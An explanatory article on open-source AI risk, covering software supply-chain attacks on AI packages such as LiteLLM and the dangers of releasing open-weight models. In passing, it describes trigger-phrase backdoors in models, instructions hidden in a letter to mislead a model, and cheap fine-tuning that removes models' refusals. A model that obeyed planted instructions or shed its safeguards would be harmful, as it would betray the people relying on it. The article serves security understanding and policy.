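# Open-source AI risk: from software supply chains to model weights

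## Packages, model weights and two kinds of harm

Open-source AI risk is a loose name for the dangers of AI software and models that anyone can download. At first it referred to the risk that the freely shared code AI software depends on might contain flaws or have been deliberately tampered with. Once companies began to publish the models themselves, it also covered the danger of giving anyone access to a capable model. More recently, it has come to include reliance on models from foreign suppliers. These risks call for different remedies, but the shared name makes them easy to confuse.

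Suppose an insurance firm wants to summarise claimants' letters. The letters are confidential, so the firm would rather run a language model on its own machine than send the text to another company. An employee downloads a suitable model from a public site, installs free software to run it, and has summaries by the afternoon.

### Packages and registries

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, modify and share. Much of it is distributed as packages, which are units of reusable software that other programs install and depend on. A package that another package needs in order to work is called its dependency. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so one install command on the employee's machine may bring in dozens of packages by authors the firm has never heard of. Packages come from a registry, a public service that stores them and distributes them by name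 and version. The main registry is PyPI for Python, the language of most AI software, and npm for JavaScript. In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) reported more than 130,000 new projects, 3.9 million new files and an average of 81,000 requests a second.

In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) mapped the open-source packages used with language models. They collected 54,393 candidate packages from PyPI and npm, kept the 13,486 related to language models, and recorded which of them import which others. About 72% of the resulting dependency trees contain fewer than five packages, but a few packages have a great many dependents. The five most connected average 1,207 dependents each, and a flaw in transformers, a widely used library for running language models, can reach more than 1,300 packages directly or indirectly. Because Hu and colleagues left out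 general-purpose tools, the full list of what the firm has installed would be longer than their map suggests.

### Weights, fine-tunes and converted copies

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it turns input into output. Running the model also requires a description of its architecture and some code that carries out the calculation. Nobody can read a file of several billion weights the way a programmer can read a line of source code and see what it does. A checkpoint is one or more files that store the weights at some point in training, and the one a developer publishes is usually the last of many.

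An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that people who say "open models" typically mean only this. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can at most send the model requests over the internet.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most people start from someone else's. Training that model further on new examples produces a fine-tune. People can also train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user loads on top of the unchanged original. The course text *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) advises beginners to publish the adapter alone and to state the exact base model and revision it belongs to. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model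 can run on a smaller machine, and many quantized copies use the GGUF file format.

Quantizing a model's weights discards information. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, devised a measure of the distance between two models' weights, which runs from 0 for models that are the same in every way that affects their output to about 1.57 for unrelated models. In tests on small language models, 100 steps of fine-tuning moved a model by 0.018, and storing it in eight bits moved it by 0.020. Storing it in four bits moved it by 0.258, and in three bits by 0.528. The distance measures behaviour only indirectly, because it compares weights, but a four-bit copy clearly differs from the original in more than size.

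People publish all these variants on model hubs, of which Hugging Face is the largest. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed the 1.86 million models on the site at the time and drew family trees from their records. The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, illustrates how a release can spread. Eighteen models descended from it directly, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own, and by the time of the study the family had 147 members over five generations.

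The records behind such trees vary in quality. Each model on the hub can have a model card, a page that describes it. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader names the base model there, and the hub infers the type of relation unless the uploader sets it. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of all models had no card, and that a derived model's card was on average roughly half as long as its parent's. Ritch compared weights directly and found several models whose stated parents look wrong. A benchmark that researchers had built to test such comparisons also appears to have contained a mistake. It listed one reasoning model as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's own card names a different, much smaller base.

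A large laboratory trained and published the open-weight model behind the insurance firm's file. A university group fine-tuned it on business correspondence. A volunteer then converted the fine-tune to a four-bit GGUF file and uploaded it under a personal account. The employee chose that file because it fitted in the machine's memory. The firm has no contract with the laboratory, the university group, the volunteer or the people who wrote the packages that load the file.

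### What counts as open-source AI

The employee would probably call the model "open source", but whether that is right depends on what the laboratory published besides the weights. A developer can release weights, code, data and documentation separately and under different restrictions, as NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, pointed out in a July 2024 report.

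Ordinary open-source software comes with its source code, which programmers can edit and use to rebuild the program. An open-weight model is a finished product that people can run and alter, for instance by fine-tuning, but they often have no way to find out what went into it. If the developer also publishes the training data and training code, outsiders can search the data for the origin of odd behaviour and, given enough computing power, train the model again. A model with public weights may also have a licence that does not meet the accepted criteria for open source. CSET gives Meta's Llama 2 as an example.

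The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate one for AI. Under it, an open-source AI system is one that people are free to use for any purpose without asking permission, to study, to modify and to share. These freedoms are worth little without the right materials, so the developer must also provide:

- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
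- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data information must describe where all the training data came from, how the developer selected and labelled it, and what was filtered out, even for data the developer cannot share. It must also list any data that is public or that others can obtain, including for a fee. The same requirements apply to weights offered on their own as "open source weights".

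*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require every developer to release all their training data, which was the most disputed point in its drafting. In it, the Open Source Initiative defends this choice with cases such as medical records, where the law may permit training on data but not resharing it. Critics hold that anything short of the full data compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. The Initiative replies that requiring full data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It also argues that training data is not equivalent to a program's source code, since people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. Even under this more lenient rule, many models described as open source do not qualify. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 were among the models that met it, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral were among those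 that did not.

The definition does not cover safety, so a model can meet every requirement and still be dangerous. Developers may choose whether to take precautions, but their licence cannot forbid harmful uses, because users must be free to use the system "for any purpose".

The critics' point about data has some force for someone deciding whether to trust a model, and the US government has moved towards it. On 30 July 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian government networks, published a guide to open-source software for federal agencies. Jamison's *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies* (2026) reports that agencies should not class an AI system as open source for risk management unless they can verify transparency into its key components, including training data. Where that information is missing,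 CISA advises them to treat the system as proprietary software with incomplete provenance, meaning that it lacks a full record of where it came from and how it was made, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). On that advice, the insurance firm should treat its free download much as it would a closed commercial product, although a commercial product would come with a vendor to contact.

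### Harms the deployer wants and harms the deployer wants to avoid

CISA's *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, published in July 2024, proposed sorting harms by whether the deployer, the person or organisation that runs the model, intends them. The deployer seeks some harms, such as a cyberattack or a sexual image of someone who never consented to it, and wants to prevent others, such as a security flaw in a model used by a power company. Because the Open Source Initiative had not yet finished its definition, CISA wrote of "open foundation models", meaning models with widely available weights.

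Both kinds of harm can happen at the insurance firm. If a dishonest employee has the model write forged claims, the person running the model intends the harm. The model could also contain a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If a certain phrase in a letter triggers the model to describe a doubtful claim as sound, the firm is the victim.

CISA argued that protections built into a model are more feasible against harms the deployer does not want than against harms the deployer seeks, since a deployer who controls the weights can remove the protections. If a laboratory has trained its model to refuse requests for help with fraud, anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusal away or find a copy from which someone else has already removed it. The laboratory can neither prevent this nor recall the copy. CISA accepted that malicious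 deployers will inevitably get round many protections, so its remedies for the harms they seek lie largely outside the model. Against cyberattacks, it recommended software that resists the most common kinds of attack, whatever tools the attacker uses. For abusive images, it suggested support for victims and one measure inside the model, filtering the training data so that a widely distributed model never learns to produce them. Filtering is harder to undo than a refusal because the model lacks the ability itself, though a determined deployer might still train it in. It was uncertain at the time how well such measures hold up. *Public Safety*, a chapter of NTIA's July 2024 report, accepted that weakening a model's dangerous abilities before release might work, but described technical understanding of the relative strength of different safeguards as limited.

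A deployer that does not want the harm can use its control over the weights to keep the laboratory's protections in place. The insurance firm has no reason to remove them, and it will keep the recommended settings and install a corrected version if it hears of one. A claimant who wants the harm could still hide instructions in a letter to mislead the model. But this is much easier to defend against than misuse by a deployer who wants the harm, because the claimant controls only a letter, not the machine running the model.

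Even in the easier case, the firm's good intentions will not uncover a backdoor, and fine-tuning and conversion may have removed a protection that the laboratory built in. CISA proposed that developers train models in a publicly verifiable way or on public data, so that others can study them and gain confidence that they contain no vulnerabilities or backdoors. It wrote that users who have the weights and training code but not the data have only a limited ability to understand, verify or mitigate a model's flaws. How much public scrutiny improves security is disputed even for ordinary software.

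In a reply, OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, compared CISA's two classes of harm with ordinary software, where an author may write a package to do harm or may introduce a serious vulnerability by accident. This comparison shifts the question from the deployer's intentions to the author's. Someone who poisons a package means harm, but the company that installs it does not, so CISA's scheme would class the harm as accidental. The author's intentions and the deployer's therefore have to be considered separately.

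### A stripped model that carries malware

A model that endangers both its user and other people is a harder case for CISA's scheme. Suppose a fraudster wants a model that will help with scam messages and finds an "uncensored" copy of a well-known model on a hub. The uploader has removed the model's safeguards and hidden malicious code in the file. When the fraudster loads the file, the code copies the passwords on the machine. Security researchers have found malware in models labeled "uncensored".

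CISA's scheme can handle this case if it is applied to harms rather than to people or files. The deployer wants the scam but not the theft of his passwords, even though both came from a single download. However, the inference from the kind of harm to the remedy does not hold here. A protection built into the model should have a good chance against a harm the deployer does not want, but no amount of training would have prevented this theft, because the malicious code runs while the file is loading, before the model produces any output. Protection has to come from the file format, the loading software or the hub. The fraudster is also not the cooperative deployer that the argument assumes. He would welcome a malware scan, but he chose a stranger's altered copy over the original developer's release, and he is unlikely to report the theft.

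A hub that removes the malicious code protects fraudsters who download the model, but it also protects people with legitimate uses for it. A novelist may want a model that won't refuse to write a violent scene, and a security tester may need one that will discuss attacks. For them, the password theft is the only harm. The stolen passwords may also open accounts that belong to an employer or to customers, who took no part in the download.

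Someone else can also become the deployer. If the malware gives its author control of the machine, the author can run the stripped model there for his own purposes. He is then the deployer, so the harm he does with the model is harm the deployer wants, even if the computer's owner never wanted any.

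## Open-source risk as a compromised software dependency

In its first meaning, open-source risk is the risk that users are harmed by code they chose to trust. The insurance firm's employee only wanted a program that runs a language model, but the install command also installs dozens of other packages. If one of them contains a serious flaw or a password stealer, the firm suffers the harm. A supply-chain attack is an attack that reaches its victim through something the victim obtains from a supplier and trusts.

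Programmers knew of the problem long before public registries existed. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), co-creator of the Unix operating system, described tampering with a compiler, the program that translates source code into the binary file a machine runs. Whenever the compiler translated Unix's login program, it added a password known to Thompson, which would let him log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he made a second one. When the compiler translated a new version of itself, it inserted both changes into the result. Thompson could then delete them from the source. Every later compiler built with the altered one would still carry both changes, and nobody could find them by reading the source code.

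Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this rules out nearly all software, including everything on the insurance firm's machine. The lecture's subtitle suggests, more practically, that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. Most later attackers have used cruder methods than his but exploited the same two weak points. Users run a file that may not match the source code others have inspected, and they rely on people they have never met.

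### Five ways a dependency can fail

The simplest failure is an accidental flaw in a library that many programs share. Log4j is a free Java package for logging what a program does. In December 2021, a flaw in it known as Log4Shell became public. An attacker could make a program fetch and run code from elsewhere by getting it to log a specially written piece of text. This was often easy, because programs routinely log web requests and user names. The flaw had been in the package since 2013 and received the maximum severity score of 10. Google's engineers found that more than 17,000 packages, about 4% of the main Java registry, depended on the vulnerable component. Most depended on it only through other packages, often several levels down, so many developers did not know they were using it.

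An attacker can also leave the stored source code alone and corrupt the system that builds it. SolarWinds sells a program called Orion that monitors corporate networks. Intruders placed malware on its build system, where it replaced one source file while Orion was compiling and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a routine update. About 18,000 customers installed an affected version in 2020. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Orion is a closed commercial product, so this was not strictly an open-source incident. But open-source projects have build systems too, and the SolarWinds attack is the best-known real attack to resemble Thompson's.

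Many open-source packages depend on one or two unpaid maintainers, the people with the authority to accept changes and publish releases. An attacker can steal a maintainer's account or, with patience, become a maintainer. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to xz Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan got that control, and in February and March 2024 published two versions with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's servers. Part of the malicious code was in the release archives but not in the public repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first bad release, because remote logins were taking half a second longer than they should. By then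 it had reached mainly test editions of Linux.

An attacker who uses a confusable name needs no access to the real project. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name that is one typo away from that of a popular package. In dependency confusion, the attacker copies the name of a company's private package. If the attacker publishes a package with that name on a public registry, the company's installation tool may fetch it instead of the private one. The security researcher Alex Birsan tried this with packages that only reported where they had been installed. In 2021 he announced that his code had run inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal.

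In the last kind of failure, a developer withdraws working code that other projects depend on. In March 2016 Azer Koçulu withdrew 273 packages from npm after the registry gave the name of one of them to a company that wanted it. They included left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, mostly without their developers' knowledge, and for about two and a half hours they failed to build. npm then restored the package without Koçulu's consent.

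Left-pad was a protest and Log4Shell a mistake, so defences against attackers cover only part of this risk.

### Worms on npm

A stolen maintainer account used to give an attacker access only to that maintainer's packages. In September 2025, an attacker got past this limit with a self-spreading program, or worm, known as Shai-Hulud. When a developer installed an infected npm package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found an npm publishing token, it used the token to release infected versions of that developer's own packages, which spread the worm to whoever installed them. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages, and a second wave followed in November.

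A larger successor, ChainDrop, appeared on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library with around 127 million weekly downloads. The worm then spread to packages associated with the delivery company Deliveroo and the software company Qlik. Counts of the damage vary. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports 444 poisoned packages and 2,212 poisoned versions within four hours, with the number still rising. Two days later, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency reported over 1,300 versions in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (CSA Singapore, 2026) and put the affected packages' combined downloads at two billion a month. The first Shai-Hulud wave hit a similar number of packages, but they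 were much less popular. The download figure describes the packages' usual traffic, and the number of machines that installed a poisoned version must be far smaller.

Each poisoned version also carried a valid provenance record. The attackers had put their files into the project's main source code and then triggered a normal release, so the record correctly identified the project's own system as the builder.

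### How the problem reached AI software

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined three software frameworks, which are collections of ready-made code for building neural networks. Early worries about AI security had mostly concerned the models themselves, for example images altered to fool a classifier. A short program written with TensorFlow relied on more than 887,000 lines of framework code and 97 other Python modules. Caffe, a smaller framework, depended on 137 libraries.

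The team found dozens of flaws, 15 of which were listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. All 15 were in packages the frameworks depended on, 11 of them in OpenCV, an image-processing library. A malformed sound file made a sample sound classifier hang, and a malformed image let the team take control of a machine running a sample image classifier. They also argued that an attacker could use such bugs to overwrite a classifier's answer, which would achieve the same result as fooling the model without having to understand it.

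Xiao and colleagues' reliance on fuzzing may partly explain this pattern. In fuzzing, a tester feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing tools look for inputs that make a program take new paths through its code, but nearly every image takes the same path through a neural network. The researchers were therefore more likely to find errors in the code that opens image files than in the model's calculations. Seven years later, in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 3,049 vulnerabilities from deep-learning tools, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and OpenCV. They concluded that flaws in such systems are harder to detect and fix than traditional ones.

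These flaws were accidental, like Log4Shell. Deliberate attacks followed. PyTorch, the framework most AI researchers use, publishes an experimental "nightly" version every day. In 2022 this version depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. In late December someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the installation tool gave it priority over the real one. For five days, anyone who installed the nightly version on Linux in the usual way also got a program that copied files and login keys from their machine. The malicious package was downloaded more than 2,300 times. The attack used dependency confusion, which Birsan had described less than two years earlier. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

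In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular package for detecting objects in images. They exploited a weakness in the project's automated build process on GitHub so that it published two versions containing a program that mined cryptocurrency for them. The maintainers removed those versions, but within days the attackers used a stolen PyPI token to publish two more. As with SolarWinds, reading the project's source code would not have revealed the malicious code.

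Such attacks became much more frequent in 2026. On 30 April attackers published two malicious versions of Lightning, a library for training models, according to Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026). On 11 May a related campaign hit more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including Mistral AI's package for using its models. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, the most visibly affected AI package, twice.

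### LiteLLM in March and October 2026

LiteLLM lets a program use more than 100 language models from different companies through a single interface. To do this it needs the customer's access keys for those companies, which makes it an attractive target for thieves.

The first attack began when attackers compromised Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through the scanner. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's usual release process. The source code on GitHub remained clean, but both uploaded versions contained malware that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets.

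LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while NHS England Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) places PyPI's quarantine almost three hours after the upload. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's analysis of PyPI's records, which found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no version restriction that would have excluded the bad releases. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run bundle of the software, were safe because it specified exact versions. But keeping to exact versions can also leave users without security repairs, and a user who never updated would have missed the one for Log4Shell.

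LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with stronger checks, but on 21 October the new process published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the cause to a mistake in May, when someone at the company put a configuration file containing a master key in a public repository. Colleagues quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter an internal system for running AI agents, found a token there with owner-level access to all the company's code, and used that token to steal the tokens of two engineers.

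A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker pointed the release system at malicious code, started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. LiteLLM said its pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware. Jensen and Wang add that someone with an owner's token could have removed the original approval rule anyway.

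PyPI offered the release for about two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. This fits a known crime, "LLMjacking", in which thieves run AI services on someone else's account at the owner's expense.

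The October attack gave the deepest access of any confirmed compromise of an AI package in 2026. The attacker controlled the company's code as well as one publishing token, and the malware also reached the container images that had been safe in March. The damage to users is harder to compare. The March and October download counts are nearly equal, and they include automated systems that may fetch the same file many times. Five days after the October attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach.

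Neither attack required any knowledge of how language models work. They relate to AI because of what the thieves wanted to steal. Jensen and Wang found that the intruder had mainly searched the company's systems for keys to paid AI models.

### Package names that language models invent

Language models are also a new source of package names for attackers to exploit. Programs written by a model sometimes come with instructions to install a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices the invented name can register it and wait for someone else to receive the same instructions. This is called slopsquatting, a variant of typosquatting that exploits models' mistakes instead of typing errors.

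Slopsquatting works only if models invent the same package names repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *We Have a Package for You!*. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked every recommended package against the registries. Almost 20% of the recommended packages did not exist. The average rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open-weight ones. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%.

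Those models are old, and the rates for current ones may be much lower. But a low rate may still be enough for an attacker when many people ask for code. Automation could also make the remaining mistakes more dangerous, because a programmer may hesitate over an unfamiliar package name, while an AI agent with permission to install software may install the package before anyone reads the name. Checking that the package exists does not help once the attacker has registered it.

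An earlier experiment suggests that people do install such packages. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli. The real tool of that name comes in a package with a different name, so Lanyado registered the invented name with an empty package, where an attacker could have put malware. The package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the Chinese company Alibaba included it in the installation instructions for one of its projects.

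### The user as victim

People who use "open-source risk" in this first sense assume that the user is the victim and that a clean copy of the software would be harmless. In CISA's terms, every harm here is one the deployer wants to avoid. The remedies are therefore meant to give users a working copy without the fault. Log4j's maintainers corrected the flaw, npm restored left-pad, and PyPI removed the poisoned versions of LiteLLM.

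Replacing the file does not always undo the harm. A firm that installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 had to change every password and key the affected machine could reach, because the attackers still had the ones they had stolen. The harm may also spread to other people, as when attackers use a stolen npm token to infect the users of another package. Even so, the harm in these cases began with a faulty copy of the software.

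The assumption does not hold for all ordinary software. Impacket, a Python package on PyPI for working with network protocols, is popular with security testers, who use it to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. Intruders also use it, to move through networks they have broken into. They too need a copy that nobody has tampered with, and the better it works, the more harm they can do to the people they attack.

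## Open-source risk as the release of a dangerous capability

Like Impacket, an open-weight model can be dangerous even when the file is authentic and works as its developer intended, because of what it lets people do to others. Suppose a fraud ring downloads the same language model as the insurance firm and uses it to forge claimants' letters. The ring's file would pass a check that it matches the laboratory's original, but the check would not protect the insurers who pay out on the forgeries. Supplying a clean copy would not help either, because the ring already has one.

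In this second meaning, open-source risk is the risk that publishing a model gives people the ability to cause serious harm. The developer has to make the most important decision before anyone downloads the model.

### From GPT-2 to the NTIA report

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs, and held back the largest version. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Some researchers dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt. OpenAI published a small version at once and larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied possible misuse. In November it published the full model, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The staged release gave OpenAI several chances to stop, which it would not have had after publishing everything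 in February.

In February 2023 Meta took a different precaution with LLaMA, a family of much more capable models, by offering the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and copies spread through peer-to-peer file sharing. Meta had no way to get them back. In July it published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use.

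Later that year, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made a detailed case for keeping some models closed. They accepted that openness had so far brought large net benefits in software and most of AI, and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. They worried about models they expected soon, which might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Once such a model was public, its users could disable the safeguards and add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning. They also argued that developers could obtain many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways, such as by releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors special access. They therefore concluded that some models should stay closed "at least initially", until safeguards improved or society became more resilient.

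In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined marginal risk as the danger an open model adds to what already exists. Their method for estimating it has six steps: identifying a specific threat, the risk that exists without open models, the defences that exist without them, the evidence that open models make things worse, the ease of building new defences, and the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found that only one completed all six. They concluded that the other studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, not that those studies were wrong.

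In their own two trial analyses, they judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use open models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had made these pictures easy for non-experts to produce, sometimes on a phone, and there were already victims.

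The US government took up the same approach. An executive order of October 2023 had asked the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights, and in July 2024 NTIA recommended monitoring them without mandating restrictions. The law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that the agency considered the risks specific to open weights and set aside the general risks of AI. NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if necessary. According to the news site FedScoop, collecting evidence could include compulsory audits, and acting on it could include restricting access. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently.

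### The four premises

The case against releasing a particular model has four premises:

1. The model gives people a serious ability to do harm.
2. They can remove its safeguards.
3. The developer cannot recall the copies.
4. The harm the release adds outweighs its benefits.

The argument depends on all four, because a weak model does little damage even if nobody can recall it, and a very capable one might be safe to publish if its safeguards held.

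### Whether the model adds a serious capability

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before the release, OpenAI examined whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it.

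In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company tried to find out. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train the released one further. Acting as that attacker, they removed the model's refusals and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

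OpenAI's researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High. On a test of practical knowledge that biologists seldom write down, the altered model scored one point above o3. It scored below o3 on the other internal biology tests, and it remained worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, helped to run further tests, in which the altered model did about as well as o3 and some 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model at the time. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and the model completed none of the attacks on simulated networks without hints.

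OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High and that it might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

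A sceptic can accept these scores and still doubt that they matter. Much of the information a model can give about pathogens is already on the internet, and a person who has read it all must still succeed in a laboratory. A trial by the research organisation Active Site in the summer of 2025 supports this view. The 153 participants, all novices, attempted tasks modelled on recovering a virus from its genetic material. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of those with language models and 7% of those without completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

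Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. A model from 2026 gave correct advice where one from mid-2025 had gone wrong. This weakens the sceptic's case considerably, because the trial tested models with a fault that newer ones have partly overcome. It does not show that novices would now succeed, since the reanalysis examined only the advice and did not repeat the laboratory trial.

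Cybersecurity is easier to test, because a model can carry out an entire attack on a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got about as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. On 70 shorter tasks, it matched the best closed models from four months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models.

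That same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, six steps further than GLM-5.2, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It did worse on a test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, where it failed to turn any of the flaws into attacks that could run arbitrary code, compared with about 20 for the leading models. Moonshot released the weights after the evaluation, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

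The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The two institutes therefore limited their conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" that an attacker has already entered, though many real businesses run systems like these.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend on what testers measure. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on a mix of cybersecurity, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). AISI found the same model five months behind on its short cybersecurity tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2's general abilities to a closed model six months older, but its cybersecurity abilities to one four months older. In both cases the lag was shorter in cybersecurity, where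 misuse is a particular worry.

Even so, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) went too far when it said in June that open models had closed the gap with the frontier, because the July tests of Kimi K3 found a large gap.

For a criminal, however, the gap may be smaller than those tests suggest. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards off to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) allows for this difference by recommending that an open model be judged by the most a well-resourced user could get it to do through fine-tuning. An open model would then count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one.

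### Whether users can remove the safeguards

Soon after Llama 2's release in 2023, a team at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of a mid-sized version while preserving its general abilities. Two years later, Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, again without making it less capable. In AISI's tests of recent open models, safeguards posed almost no obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a large group of experts, also concludes that users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones.

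Closed models have weak safeguards too. In 2023 another group of researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, for less than 20 cents, using the company's customisation service. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. But the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer and repair a safeguard that fails, all of which a developer gives up by releasing a model openly.

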